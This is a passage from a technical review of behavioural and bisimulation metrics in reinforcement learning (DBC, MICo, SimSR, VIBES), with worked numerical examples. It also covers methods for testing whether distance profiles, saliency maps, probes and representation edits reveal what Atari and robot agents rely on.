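Here P̂(s) is a learned model's prediction of the next representation, given as a Gaussian with a centre and a spread. W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that squares the distances over which probability is moved. For two Gaussians, its square is the squared distance between the centres plus the squared difference between the spreads, so we can compute it without searching for the best transport plan. However, a Gaussian poorly describes a future with two separate outcomes. If a shot will either hit or miss, the Gaussian also assigns probability to everything in between.

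The distance in DBC is less well defined than the formula suggests. The paper compares φ(s) and φ(t) by summing the absolute differences between their features, but W₂ uses Euclidean distance for the next states. Two vectors that differ by 1 in each of two features are 2 apart on the first measure and 1.41 apart on the second. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), who examined the public code in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, list a third measure, the Huber distance, as a stand-in for Euclidean distance. A researcher reading a DBC agent's vectors needs to know which measure its training used.

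Zhang, McAllister and colleagues drew t-SNE maps of their agents' latent spaces to see what the agents had learned. In one test, videos of natural scenes played behind a simulated robot. Images with similar robot poses but very different backgrounds were close together, while the same pairs were far apart in the latent space of a network trained to reconstruct its input images. In a driving simulator, images with an obstacle on the right were close together whether the obstacle was a dark wall, a bright car or a truck.

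These are selected examples from t-SNE maps, which can change drastically from one run to the next. An agent's ability to cope with a video background is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Luo and colleagues found that the greyscale videos common in such tests were not much harder than a plain background, even for soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC is a standard algorithm with no metric loss.

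A profile of such an agent leaves out differences that don't affect the reward. In the driving example, if a wall, a car and a truck have the same consequences for the reward, the training target puts them at distance zero, so a flat curve is the intended result. Which differences the representation keeps depends on the reward. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues trained an encoder (the part of the network that computes φ) on walking and successfully reused it for standing and running. They note that it would not work for picking up objects, because objects have no effect on the reward for walking.

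### Comparing two independent futures

MICo, short for "matching under independent couplings", avoids the learned model of the environment. Its distance satisfies

U(x, y) = |R^π(x) − R^π(y)| + γ E[U(x′, y′)],

where x′ and y′ are next states under the policy, sampled independently of each other. The on-policy bisimulation metric instead pairs up the possible next states in the cheapest way.

We can picture two copies of the agent playing separate games, one starting from x and one from y. At each step, we take the difference between the average rewards for their current states, discount it and add it to a running total. U(x, y) is the average total. Castro and colleagues prove that U is an ordinary value function for a larger environment, in which each state is a pair of original states and the reward is the difference between their rewards. Standard value-learning algorithms can therefore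 learn U.

The simplest version stores U in a table. It takes one transition from x and one from y, with rewards r and q, and updates the entry for the pair:

U(x, y) ← (1 − ε) U(x, y) + ε [ |r − q| + γ U(x′, y′) ].

The step size ε controls how far the entry moves. Suppose U(x, y) is 1.5, the rewards are 1 and 0, and the entry for the next pair is also 1.5. With γ = 0.9, the expression in square brackets is 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35, and a step size of 0.1 moves the entry to 1.585. If the agents had reached two states at distance zero, the expression would be 1 and the entry would fall to 1.45. Over many samples, these increases and decreases average out to the correct value.

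The same procedure gives a biased estimate of the bisimulation metric, because a single pair of samples is not enough to find the pairing of all possible next states with the smallest average distance. Computing MICo exactly also takes less work, which grows with the fourth power of the number of states, compared with the fifth power in practice for the bisimulation metric.

The sampled update is correct only if the reward depends on the state alone. When the reward also depends on a randomly chosen action, the update averages the absolute differences between individual rewards, whereas the definition uses the difference between average rewards. Castro and colleagues mention this restriction, which matters for a later criticism of on-policy distances.

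### A profile without a zero line

The drawback of independent sampling is that a state can be at a positive distance from itself, as can also happen with estimates of the policy similarity metric.

Castro and colleagues use the two-state environment from the section on reference states as an example. State x gives a reward of 1 and then leads with equal probability back to x or to y, which never gives a reward and always leads back to itself. Taking γ = 0.9 reproduces their figures. U(y, y) is 0, and the other distances are

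U(x, y) = 1 + 0.9 × ½ U(x, y), so U(x, y) ≈ 1.82,

U(x, x) = 0.9 × [¼ U(x, x) + ½ U(x, y)], so U(x, x) ≈ 1.06.

In the second line, both copies start in x and receive the same reward. A quarter of the time both stay in x, and half the time only one stays, leaving them in different states. The remaining quarter contributes nothing because both copies move to y.

The value that marks an exact match in a MICo profile therefore depends on which state is the reference. With x as the reference, the profile starts at 1.06 and returns to 1.06 whenever the agent is in x again. If the reference is y, an exact match gives 0.

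Another state can even be closer to the reference than the reference is to itself. Suppose s leads with equal probability to three states whose only rewards are −1, 0 and 1 respectively, while t always leads to the one with reward 0. With γ = 0.9, the distance from s to itself is 0.8, but the distance from s to t is only 0.6. A profile of distances from s would therefore be lower at t than at s, although the two states have different futures.

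Self-distance measures how much randomness affects the rewards ahead. Castro and colleagues state that it is zero only when the future is deterministic, but it is also zero when the randomness never affects rewards, as with the floor changes in the two-storey maze. A profile mixes self-distance with the difference from the reference. Plotting each state's self-distance alongside the profile would help to separate the two.

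Castro and colleagues also define a *reduced distance*, which subtracts half of each state's self-distance:

ΠU(x, y) = U(x, y) − ½ U(x, x) − ½ U(y, y).

Every state is now at distance zero from itself, so the profile has a zero line again. But the correction can break the value bound, because two states may now differ in value by more than the distance between them. In the example, the reduced distance between x and y is 1.82 − 0.53 = 1.29, while their values differ by 1.82.

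The shortfall can be much larger when two states differ only slightly in their chances of a reward. Suppose the next state gives a single reward of 1 with probability 0.6 from s and 0.5 from t, and otherwise nothing. With γ = 0.9, the values of s and t differ by 0.09, but their reduced distance is only 0.009. For any two probabilities in this example, the value difference is γ times the difference in probability, while the reduced distance is γ times its square. A profile of reduced distances could therefore look flat while the agent's chances of scoring were slowly changing. Taking the square root of the reduced distance would largely correct this, giving 0.095 here.

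To see whether the bound usually holds, Castro and colleagues generated random environments with rewards between 0 and 1 and tried 100 random policies in each. They subtracted the value difference from the distance and averaged the result over all pairs of states. The average for the reduced distance was positive and smaller than the averages for U and the on-policy bisimulation metric, so the reduced distance is a reasonably close guide to value differences on average. But we can't tell from an average how often the bound fails. If the results for four pairs were 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, the average would be 0.25 even though one pair broke the bound.

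They also tested how well the reduced distance preserves information about value. In a grid world with four rooms, they used the distances to place the states on a low-dimensional map, then predicted each state's value linearly from its position. The errors were about the same as with a map based on the on-policy bisimulation metric.

### What the vectors can express

Euclidean distance cannot represent a positive self-distance, because every vector is at distance zero from itself. For deep networks, Castro and colleagues therefore estimate U with a formula that combines the lengths of two vectors with the angle θ between them:

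U(x, y) ≈ ½ (‖φ(x)‖² + ‖φ(y)‖²) + βθ.

When we compare a state with itself, the angle is zero, so the formula estimates the self-distance as the squared length of the state's vector, ‖φ(x)‖². For two different states, β times the angle between their vectors estimates the reduced distance. A researcher who wants to plot MICo distances has to choose between these quantities, neither of which is the Euclidean distance between the vectors.

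The main experiments used β = 0.1. An angle is at most π, so the angular term is at most 0.1π ≈ 0.31. Even in the two-state example, this is too small to match the reduced distance of 1.29. If the vectors' lengths gave the correct self-distances, the formula could reach at most 0.53 + 0.31 = 0.84 for x and y, less than half the true distance of 1.82.

The problem is worse in a deterministic game, where every self-distance should be zero. In the earlier Space Invaders example, a typical state was about 12 away from the opening. The formula cannot give both a self-distance of 0 and a distance of 12 between different states. Most training pairs contain two different states, so the network would probably learn long vectors whose lengths make up most of the 12.

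A profile of the full distance would then carry very little information about its reference state. The length of the reference vector only moves the curve up or down, and the angle can change it by at most 0.31. Almost all of the curve's shape would come from the length of the current vector, so the profile would look much the same from every reference. A profile of the angles alone would depend on the reference, but its plateaus might just be states whose vectors training had turned as far from the reference as it could. A larger β raises the 0.31 limit, and Castro and colleagues also tried other values of β.

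The training loss compares this estimate with the target |r − q| + γU(x′, y′), in which the last term comes from an older copy of the network. The total loss is

(1 − α) × the agent's usual loss + α × the MICo loss.

Castro and colleagues set α to 0.01 for DQN and Rainbow and to 0.5 for agents that learn quantiles of future reward. They attribute the difference to the scales of the agents' usual losses, so α alone does not measure how strongly MICo shaped a representation.

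Two details of the training affect how to read the result. The MICo loss uses the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. Castro and colleagues chose it because large distances otherwise dominated training and made the agents play worse. The Huber loss emphasizes getting small distances right, so the low parts of a profile are more reliable than the heights of its peaks. Also, the replay buffer contains moves from earlier versions of the agent, while the definition of U refers to a single policy. Castro avoided this problem with ψ by training it on data from a finished agent.

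### Equal scores, different latent spaces

Castro and colleagues added the MICo loss to five types of agent and ran each on 60 Atari games, with five runs per game. The loss improved the overall scores of all five agents. These gains are not evidence that the agents' representations are easier to read, since an extra loss can help an agent in many ways that do not require accurate distances.

The effect on scores also depends on the agent. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) added the MICo loss to DrQ-v2, an agent that learns to control simulated robots from randomly shifted images. On seven of nine tasks, the combination scored lower than published results for DrQ-v2 alone.

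A more direct approach is to check which states lie close together. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, did this for their method, VIBES. An agent trained with VIBES learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. The training loss has two main parts:

- The current representation must predict the reward.
- The current representation must predict the next one as well as a separate network can from the full history of images and actions. If the separate network does better, the representation has lost something relevant.

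A representation that kept every detail of every image would also satisfy both requirements. VIBES therefore limits how much information the vector can carry by fixing its average length at 1 and adding a small amount of random noise. According to Freed and colleagues, this bottleneck is what pushes the representation to discard irrelevant details, but their theory does not cover the bottleneck.

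For the first test, they used a task in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. They recorded 10 trajectories of 100 states each, rendered each trajectory over 10 background videos, and mapped the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE. In the nine of the 100 trajectory-background pairs that they display, the points barely moved when only the background changed, but shifted when the trajectory changed.

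They also picked 20 random states from the agent's training data and, for each, found the five nearest vectors from other trajectories, after putting all the features on a common scale. In the six cases they show, the neighbours had different backgrounds but similar positions of the arm relative to the target. In some neighbours, the whole arrangement was rotated about the centre. This rotation doesn't change the reward or the movements the arm needs, so the behavioural distance between the two states should be zero. Two moments in a distance profile could therefore both lie near the reference even though the arm pointed in different directions.

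The strongest evidence comes from two robot-arm tasks, lifting a cube and turning a tap. Each episode used a photograph of one of 88 real rooms as its background. Freed and colleagues took 50 episodes from each of six training runs and found the five nearest neighbours of every frame, leaving out frames from the same episode. They compared VIBES with DreamerV3, an agent that learns its model by reconstructing images.

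| Task | Neighbours with the same background, VIBES | Neighbours with the same background, DreamerV3 | Return, VIBES | Return, DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift cube | 8.0% | 40.9% | 562 | 607 |
| Turn tap | 5.6% | 41.0% | 757 | 851 |

The contrast is even greater than it looks from the percentages. With 50 episodes and 88 equally likely rooms, only about 43% of frames would share their background with another episode. DreamerV3's 41% is close to that maximum, so when a frame with the same background was available, DreamerV3 nearly always placed it among the nearest neighbours. VIBES did not completely remove the effect of the background. Among frames with a possible match, about 19% of the neighbours VIBES found in the cube task shared the background, compared with less than 3% expected by chance.

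The differences in return were not statistically significant, so two agents can play about equally well even when their latent spaces are organised very differently. But Freed and colleagues' comparison does not show which part of VIBES is responsible for the difference in organisation, because the two agents differ in training objective, architecture and size (3.3 million learned parameters for VIBES and 10.5 million for DreamerV3).

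A single distance profile could easily fail to show this difference. The background stays the same throughout an episode, so if the reference comes from the same episode, both vectors in every comparison come from observations with the same background. A reference from another episode would reveal more, since a change of background could raise the whole curve.

VIBES is designed to learn a bisimulation relation rather than a metric, so its loss does not specify how far apart two different states should be. The neighbour tests are evidence that a low distance indicates similarity, but not that a peak twice as high indicates a difference twice as large.

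### When distances collapse or grow

*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) traced failures in methods like DBC to sparse rewards and poorly constrained models of the environment.

If an agent has not yet found any reward, all reward differences are zero, so the target distance between any two states is γ times the distance between their next states. A network can match these targets exactly by giving every state the same vector. Training also pushes it towards this solution, because with an accurate model of the environment, each pass multiplies the largest distance by at most γ.

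This collapse follows from the definition of behavioural distance, because states that never lead to a reward are at distance zero from each other. But an agent that cannot tell these states apart will find it hard to reach a reward. In a profile, the collapse would appear as a flat line, which might reflect only the lack of rewards in the training data.

Distances can also grow without limit. Suppose the learned model wrongly predicts next representations that are 5% further apart than the current ones. If the rewards do not differ, the new target is 0.99 × 1.05 ≈ 1.04 times the current distance. After 100 passes, the distance would be about 48 times as large. With the true transitions, bounded rewards keep the distances below a fixed limit, but an inaccurate model can produce distances above that limit.

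One of Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's remedies is to limit the size of the vectors, based on the largest distance that the range of rewards allows. This stops the vectors from growing without bound, but distances within the limit can still be wrong. They also add intrinsic rewards, which the training algorithm itself generates, typically for reaching unfamiliar states. Distances then no longer collapse when the game gives no rewards, but a peak may reflect unfamiliarity instead of the score. They also use inverse dynamics, which trains the representation to predict which action led from one state to the next. This preserves information about what the agent can control, including details that a reward-based distance would ignore.

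SimSR, a variant of MICo that Zang, Li and Wang introduced in 2022, gives every vector length 1 and measures distance as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Unlike in MICo, each vector is therefore at distance zero from itself, and no distance can exceed 2. But SimSR still samples next states independently, so when transitions are random, the target distance between a state and itself is positive. The cosine formula always gives zero for that distance, so training cannot remove the mismatch.

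### When averages hide a difference

Zhang, Wang and colleagues criticise on-policy distances for comparing only average rewards. In s1 of their three-state example, the agent chooses with equal probability between staying there for no reward and moving to s3 for a reward of 1. The choice in s2 is the same, except that the action leading to s3 has a different name. In s3, the agent always stays and receives a reward of ½.

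The average reward is ½ in every state, so the on-policy bisimulation distance between any two states is zero. Zhang, Wang and colleagues object that s1 and s2 should not be at distance zero, because the agent's policy differs between them.

This objection is convincing only if the names of the actions matter. Each sequence of rewards has the same probability from s1 as from s2, so a reward-based distance should not separate them. The metric does fail to separate s1 from s3, although s1 gives either 0 or 1 at the next step and s3 gives ½ every time. If s3 were the reference, the profile would stay at zero while the agent moved between these two states.

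Their new distance averages the absolute differences between individual rewards:

U(s, t) = E[ |r(s, a) − r(t, b)| + γ U(s′, t′) ],

where the actions a and b and the next states s′ and t′ are independent samples. With γ = 0.9, this puts s1 and s3 0.91 apart, so the new distance does detect the gamble. It puts s1 and s2 1.17 apart. (The published formula gives half of this, because the calculation uses ½ instead of the stated reward of 1 for the actions that lead to s3.)

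But s1 is also 1.17 from itself, so the new distance does not distinguish s2 from another copy of s1, and it places s1 closer to s3 than to itself. Subtracting half of each state's self-distance, as MICo does, gives a distance of 0 between s1 and s2 and 0.32 between s1 and s3. These corrected distances are much easier to interpret in a profile than the original ones.

The new formula is also closer to MICo than it appears. When rewards depend on random actions, MICo's sampled update already averages the absolute differences between individual rewards, so with transitions from the current policy it should lead to the same distances between states. The practical changes are that Zhang, Wang and colleagues apply the loss to state-action pairs, which requires an additional encoder, and let training adjust the balance between present and future.

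The training target for the distance is (1 − c) times the difference in reward plus c times the distance between the next states. The weight c starts at 0.5 and changes during training. With the MICo version, it rose in all nine robot tasks, while with SimSR it rose in some and fell in others. Because c replaces the discount factor, it determines how much later steps contribute to the distance. At 0.5, the weight halves with each step, so the distance mostly reflects the next few steps. At 0.95, a difference 14 steps ahead still has about half the weight of an immediate one. Profiles from two agents are therefore hard to compare unless the researcher reports the final value of c for each.

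With these changes, both MICo and SimSR scored higher on all nine tasks, with three runs per task. On one task, SimSR's average return rose from 95 to 857. On three of the tasks, removing either the additional encoder or the adjustable weight usually lowered the scores. But the scores do not show whether the distances between vectors became more accurate.

### How much does the metric loss contribute?

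Luo and colleagues tested the distances more directly, using 370 combinations of robot-control tasks and distractions. They compared five methods that use a metric loss with two that do not, SAC and DeepMDP. DeepMDP trains the representation to predict rewards and the representation at the next step. They call predicting the latter self-prediction.

Nobody knows the exact behavioural distances in these tasks, but researchers who add the distractions themselves know which pairs of observations should be at distance zero. Luo and colleagues took an observation from the agent's run and changed only the irrelevant part, such as the background. They measured how far this moved the representation and called the average P. They then measured the average distance between randomly chosen observations, N, and combined the two into a *denoising factor*:

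(N − P) / (N + P).

The factor is 1 if the distractions have no effect and 0 if changing the distraction moves the representation as far, on average, as switching to a random observation. P also gives a useful noise level for a profile. If the denoising factor is 0.5, P is a third of N, so a change in the distraction alone could produce a sizeable bump.

The theory does not guarantee a high factor, even with exact on-policy distances and an optimal policy. For example, when γ is 0.9, a reward of 0.9 now has the same value as a reward of 1 a step later, so an optimal agent could choose between them based on the background colour. Two states that differed only in that colour would then be 1.8 apart. That distance is a failure if the aim is to ignore the background, but correct if the aim is to find out what affects the agent's behaviour.

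An agent's denoising factor depends on its policy as well as its encoder, because the policy determines which states the agent visits. The encoder also learns from several losses at once. Luo and colleagues therefore trained a separate encoder with only the metric loss, using data from a SAC agent that the encoder could not influence. This meant that every method learned from data collected by the same kind of agent. Castro's ψ also learned alongside an agent without changing it.

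On six tasks, the separate encoders filtered out some distractions but generally did worse than an encoder trained only on self-prediction. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally did not improve it further. MICo's factor stayed relatively low, which Luo and colleagues link to its positive self-distances.

Other design choices had large effects. Layer normalisation, which puts the features of each vector on a common scale, improved most methods. On a task in which a simulated finger turns an object, it raised DeepMDP's return from 168 to 926. This was slightly above SimSR's 917, even though DeepMDP has no metric loss. SimSR performed much worse without self-prediction. DBC was consistently the weakest method in the main comparison. Freed and colleagues also found it weak on tasks with moving backgrounds and changing camera angles, where its average return was 68, compared with 701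 for VIBES.

These results cover continuous robot control, so they may not carry over to Atari. But they suggest that when a metric-trained agent ignores irrelevant details, the metric loss may not be the reason. If so, knowing which loss was used is not enough to establish what the distances between the agent's vectors mean.

The denoising factor also does not measure whether different states are the right distance apart. An encoder that ignored every distraction but placed different states at arbitrary distances would still get a perfect 1. Ruling this out requires exact distances, which are available only in environments as small as the grid world of Albers and colleagues. In larger environments, a high denoising factor makes it less likely that a peak comes from an irrelevant change, but it does not show that a higher peak marks a greater difference in behaviour.

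## How can a claim that an agent treats an event as salient be tested?

Finding an event on screen near a peak in a distance profile does not show that the event is salient to the agent, because something is usually happening on screen. Castro's Atari readings rely on such matches, with no count of how many would occur by chance. Researchers who used saliency maps had the same problem, and the tests they developed also suit distance profiles.

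### Lessons from saliency maps

A *saliency map* is a heat map over a game frame, marking the pixels that most influence the agent's output. It can be made by blurring small regions in turn and measuring how much the output changes. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A ball that gets through a tunnel in the wall can hit many bricks from above. If the map is bright around the tunnel, a viewer may infer that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

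In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents that 11 papers had based on saliency maps. Only three came with further experiments. At least one could not be tested as stated, because nobody had defined what it would mean for an agent to have "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. They recommend specifying in each claim which objects are salient, what the agent has learned about them, and what behaviour follows. They tested three such claims on agents trained with A2C, a standard algorithm, in versions of two Atari games where they could set the position of every object.

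The tunnel claim was tested by moving the bricks sideways. An agent that recognised tunnels in general should have responded to the moved tunnel much as before, but the saliency faded when the tunnel moved left and grew when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern. These results are evidence against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel, though it might still aim at tunnels where it usually makes them.

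The other two claims concerned Amidar, a maze game with enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, so Atrey and colleagues froze it, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers. The score's saliency over time was nearly the same in each case, but the agent's rewards fell by different amounts. The agent's play therefore depended on the display, but the saliency maps gave little indication of how much each change would reduce its rewards.

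In Amidar, nearby enemies also seemed more salient than distant ones. In 1,000 recorded frames, an enemy's distance correlated weakly with its salience (about −0.3) for at most two of the five enemies. When the researchers intervened to move the enemies, no correlation was stronger than 0.07, positive or negative. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them.

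Nobody has an independent record of why a trained network acts as it does, so explanations remain hard to check. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) built a copy of the Atari console whose workings are fully known and which supports saliency methods based on gradients (the rates at which outputs change with inputs). In Space Invaders, the simplest gradient from the joystick to the screen is exactly zero, even though the joystick moves the cannon. A corrected method finds the cannon. The example shows that a plausible calculation can be badly wrong, but Maier and colleagues have not yet extended the work to trained agents.

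### Lining the curve up with events

A peak near an event in one recording is likewise only a hypothesis. The following test checks whether the two go together more often than chance would allow:

1. Define the events before looking at any curve, with a rule such as "the number of aliens falls by one". Include some events that should not matter, such as the aliens reversing direction.
2. Find the events in the console's memory. A viewer who knows where the peaks are may be generous about what counts as a match.
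3. Choose a window around each event and average the distance over all the windows in many episodes. An exact reward-based distance peaks just before the reward, so a window that starts after the alien's death would miss the peak.
4. Calculate the same average at random times. A good way to do this is to shift all the event times in an episode by the same amount, wrapping around at the end, because this preserves the spacing between events.
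5. Repeat the test with several reference states and with agents trained from different random starting weights. A thousand events from one agent say a lot about that agent but little about others.

In an invented example, an episode has 12 steps, and the distances from the reference are 5, 6, 5, 9, 6, 5, 8, 6, 9, 5, 6 and 10. Aliens die at steps 4, 7 and 12, and the window is a single step. The average distance at the deaths is (9 + 8 + 10)/3 = 9, compared with 6.67 over the whole episode.

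There are 11 ways to shift the three death times. Shifting them by one step gives steps 5, 8 and 1, where the distance averages 5.67. The highest average from any shift is 8.33, so the real times rank first out of 12. If the deaths had nothing to do with the distance, this would happen by luck in about one episode in 12, so the result is weak evidence. If the real times also ranked first in a second, independent episode, the probability would fall to 1 in 144. The researcher should also report the high distance at step 9, when no alien died.

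Randomly shifting the event times assumes that an event was equally likely at any point in the episode. If the distance rises throughout a level and most deaths come late, the distance will be greater at the real times than at the random ones, even if individual deaths don't affect it. In that case, the random times should come from the same stage of other levels.

We can compare curves with different units by dividing the rise at the events by the curve's standard deviation, which measures its typical variation. In the example, the rise is 2.33 and the standard deviation is 1.75, so the *event score* is 1.33.

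### Comparing the peak with simpler curves

A high event score shows that the distance rises at the events, but not why. The researcher can calculate the same score for other curves from the same recordings. The scores below are also invented.

| Curve | Event score | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Metric network on the trained agent | 1.33 | The distance rises at the events |
| Pixel distance | 0.20 | The events change the picture a lot |
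| Value difference | 0.90 | Value alone may explain the peaks |
| Metric network on an untrained agent | 0.70 | The peaks need little or no learning by the agent |
| Metric network with shuffled rewards | 0.10 | The peaks do not depend on the rewards |

*Pixel distance* deals with explosions, flashes and other visual changes. Its low score here means that they are unlikely to explain the peaks.

*Value difference* has a score of 0.90, so much of the pattern can be recovered without a metric network. But two curves can have similar scores and peak at different events, so subtracting one score from the other isn't enough. A better check is to predict the distance from the value difference at every step and run the event test on the errors. If the errors still peak at the events, the distance contains something that this prediction misses.

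The *untrained agent* has the same layers as the trained one but random weights. Because it would play too badly to produce comparable events, the researcher feeds it the trained agent's recordings and trains a new metric network on the resulting vectors. In the example, this network gets about half the original score. The screen and the layer structure are therefore enough to produce a good part of the peak.

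A stricter version gives the metric network the game frames directly. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used a similar baseline with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained small classifiers to predict the agent's later moves from its internal activity. Classifiers given the raw board instead did far worse, which suggests that the agent had worked out much of the answer itself.

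*Shuffling the rewards* tests the metric network. The researcher randomly reassigns the rewards among the stored transitions and retrains ψ. This breaks the connection between rewards and states, so the profile of a new recording should show no peaks at the events. Any peaks that still appear probably come from changes in the vectors themselves at those moments.

### How much can the tool learn by itself?

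The idea of training on meaningless targets comes from research on language models. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a property from a network's representation. Castro's ψ is a probe for behavioural distance. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe's success shows that the representation contains the property, or only that the probe has learned the task.

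Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word in a sentence. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could get these labels right only by memorising them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
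|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also learn nearly any labels it receives. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about the representation. Castro's ψ has an advantage here because its hidden layers have only 16 units each, though it takes 1,024 numbers as input.

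Attaching a random but fixed reward to something that recurs across games, such as each horizontal position of the cannon, would be closer to a control task than shuffling the rewards. The researcher could then test how accurately ψ predicts the resulting distances in new games. A probe in a control task can apply a label it memorised for a word when that word appears in a new sentence. With shuffled rewards, what ψ memorises about one recording is of little use in the next, because exact game states rarely recur.

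But success on such a task would not be due to ψ alone, because an agent needs to represent where its cannon is. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found this problem in language models, where accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes read a random model instead of a trained one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the original control tasks are too easy, since a lookup table of words and labels can solve them with no training. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), interprets low selectivity cautiously, as a sign that we cannot tell what the probe has exploited, and the same caution makes sense for ψ.

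### Changing one thing in the game

These comparisons can show that a peak reflects something in the agent's representation, but not that the agent acts on it. To test that, a researcher has to change the event and check whether the agent acts differently. Saulières notes that explanations based on what would have to change for an agent to act differently are still under-represented in the field.

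Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. A *distortion* alters pixels but not the game, for example by painting over an alien that is still there. A *semantics-preserving* change alters the game but keeps the feature of interest, for example by moving a tunnel sideways. A *fat-hand* change alters something that matters besides its target. For example, deleting an alien at the edge of the block may change when the whole block turns around.

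In Space Invaders, a researcher could save the game just before the agent fires, make two copies, and remove the target alien from the memory of one. Both copies then run for four agent steps with the same actions, so that the alien is absent from all four frames in that copy's stack. Otherwise the agent would receive a stack in which an alien suddenly vanishes, which is an unusual event too.

If the distance and the agent's action both change, the alien affects both. If only the distance changes, ψ contains information that the agent does not use for that decision. If only the action changes, the agent relies on something the profile does not capture. The test has to start before the agent fires, because a target that has already been shot at may no longer affect the next move.

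Pong shows why such tests are necessary. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so their heights are closely related. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) describes earlier findings about agents that use the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height, even though their importance maps, which highlight the ball and both paddles, suggest that they follow the ball. These agents played worse when researchers hid the opponent or changed its behaviour. In ordinary games, a distance profile also could not show whether an agent relies on the ball or the opponent's paddle, because the two move together.

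Blüml and colleagues change games by overwriting values in the console's memory. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. Their collection, HackAtari, has grown from 50 variations of 16 games, as described in *HackAtari* (2024), to more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Most of the variations make the game easier, so a worse score is hard to attribute to difficulty. All the types of agent they tested did worse overall on the variations.

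A lower score still doesn't show what the agent relied on, since any unfamiliar picture might confuse it. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added control changes to address this in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms and measured the share of saliency on each object. The bricks accounted for about 60% in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN (a variant that learns a distribution of future rewards), but only about 20% in those trained with A2C and PPO.

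Changing the colour of the bricks made the DQN and QR-DQN agents lose nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the other agents played about as well as before. Changing the colours of the score display and the wall above the bricks altered a similar number of pixels but had no measurable effect on any agent. Generally weaker play cannot fully explain the losses, because QR-DQN agents normally scored about as well as those trained with A2C and PPO.

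Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong with a second ball that never affects the reward. Trained agents still gave this ball some saliency and sometimes went for it when they could reach only one ball. The second ball therefore affected their behaviour, but a distance profile based on rewards could miss it unless going for it changed when the agent scored with the first ball.

### Editing the representation

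Another test changes the agent's vectors directly, without changing the game. The researcher averages φ over states just before the event and subtracts the average over similar states that the event does not follow. The result is a direction v that separates the two groups. If the agent uses this difference, adding v to the representation of an ordinary state should make it behave more as it does before the event.

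In the penultimate layer of a DQN agent, we can work out the effect exactly. Adding α times v changes the value of action a by

α (wₐ · v),

where wₐ is the list of weights for that action and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. Suppose an agent values firing 0.05 above moving left, and adding v once lowers the value of firing by 0.02 relative to moving left. The choice will switch only when α is greater than 2.5. Since the event itself moves the average representation by v, the difference it makes is too small to change this decision.

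An edit to an earlier layer passes through more of the network, so the researcher has to run the agent to see the edit's effect. Bush and colleagues did this with their Sokoban agent, which has three recurrent layers that each keep 32 numbers for every square of the board. The classifiers used these numbers to predict whether the agent would next enter the square, and from which direction, and whether it would next push a box off the square, and in which direction.

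To test whether the agent used this information, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the classifier's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so after edits of similar length in random directions.

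| Layer | Agent's route, classifier direction | Agent's route, random direction | Box's route, classifier direction | Box's route, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are good evidence that the information affects what the agent does. The random edits are essential to the comparison because they also put the agent on the long route about 30% of the time. Their success rate had a standard deviation of over 30 percentage points for the agent's route, so a single random direction would have been a poor control.

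Nobody has reported a test like this for Castro's profiles. The test would need some adaptation because ψ is not linear, so no single direction increases the distance from every state. The average difference v is a reasonable substitute, but it might not capture what ψ responds to.

Researchers use similar edits on other kinds of agent. *RoboIRS* (2026) trains a linear classifier to separate a robot's successful attempts from its failures, then adds the classifier's direction to the robot's representation while the robot works. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) adds features to a language model from before reinforcement learning to test whether they are sufficient to change its behaviour, and removes them from the trained model to test whether they are necessary.

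Edits do not always confirm what a probe finds. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied language models trained with reinforcement learning on a board game. Board information was easy to read from their representations even before this training. But the middle-layer directions that training reorganised could not drive behaviour on their own, and the information became decisive only in late layers.

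An edit may also fail because it is in the wrong layer or has the wrong strength, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that results depend heavily on both. A strong edit can produce a vector that never occurs in play, and a change in behaviour then reveals little about normal decisions. It therefore makes sense to report results at several strengths, including one close to the size of the change that the real event makes to the vector.

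### Other ways to measure importance

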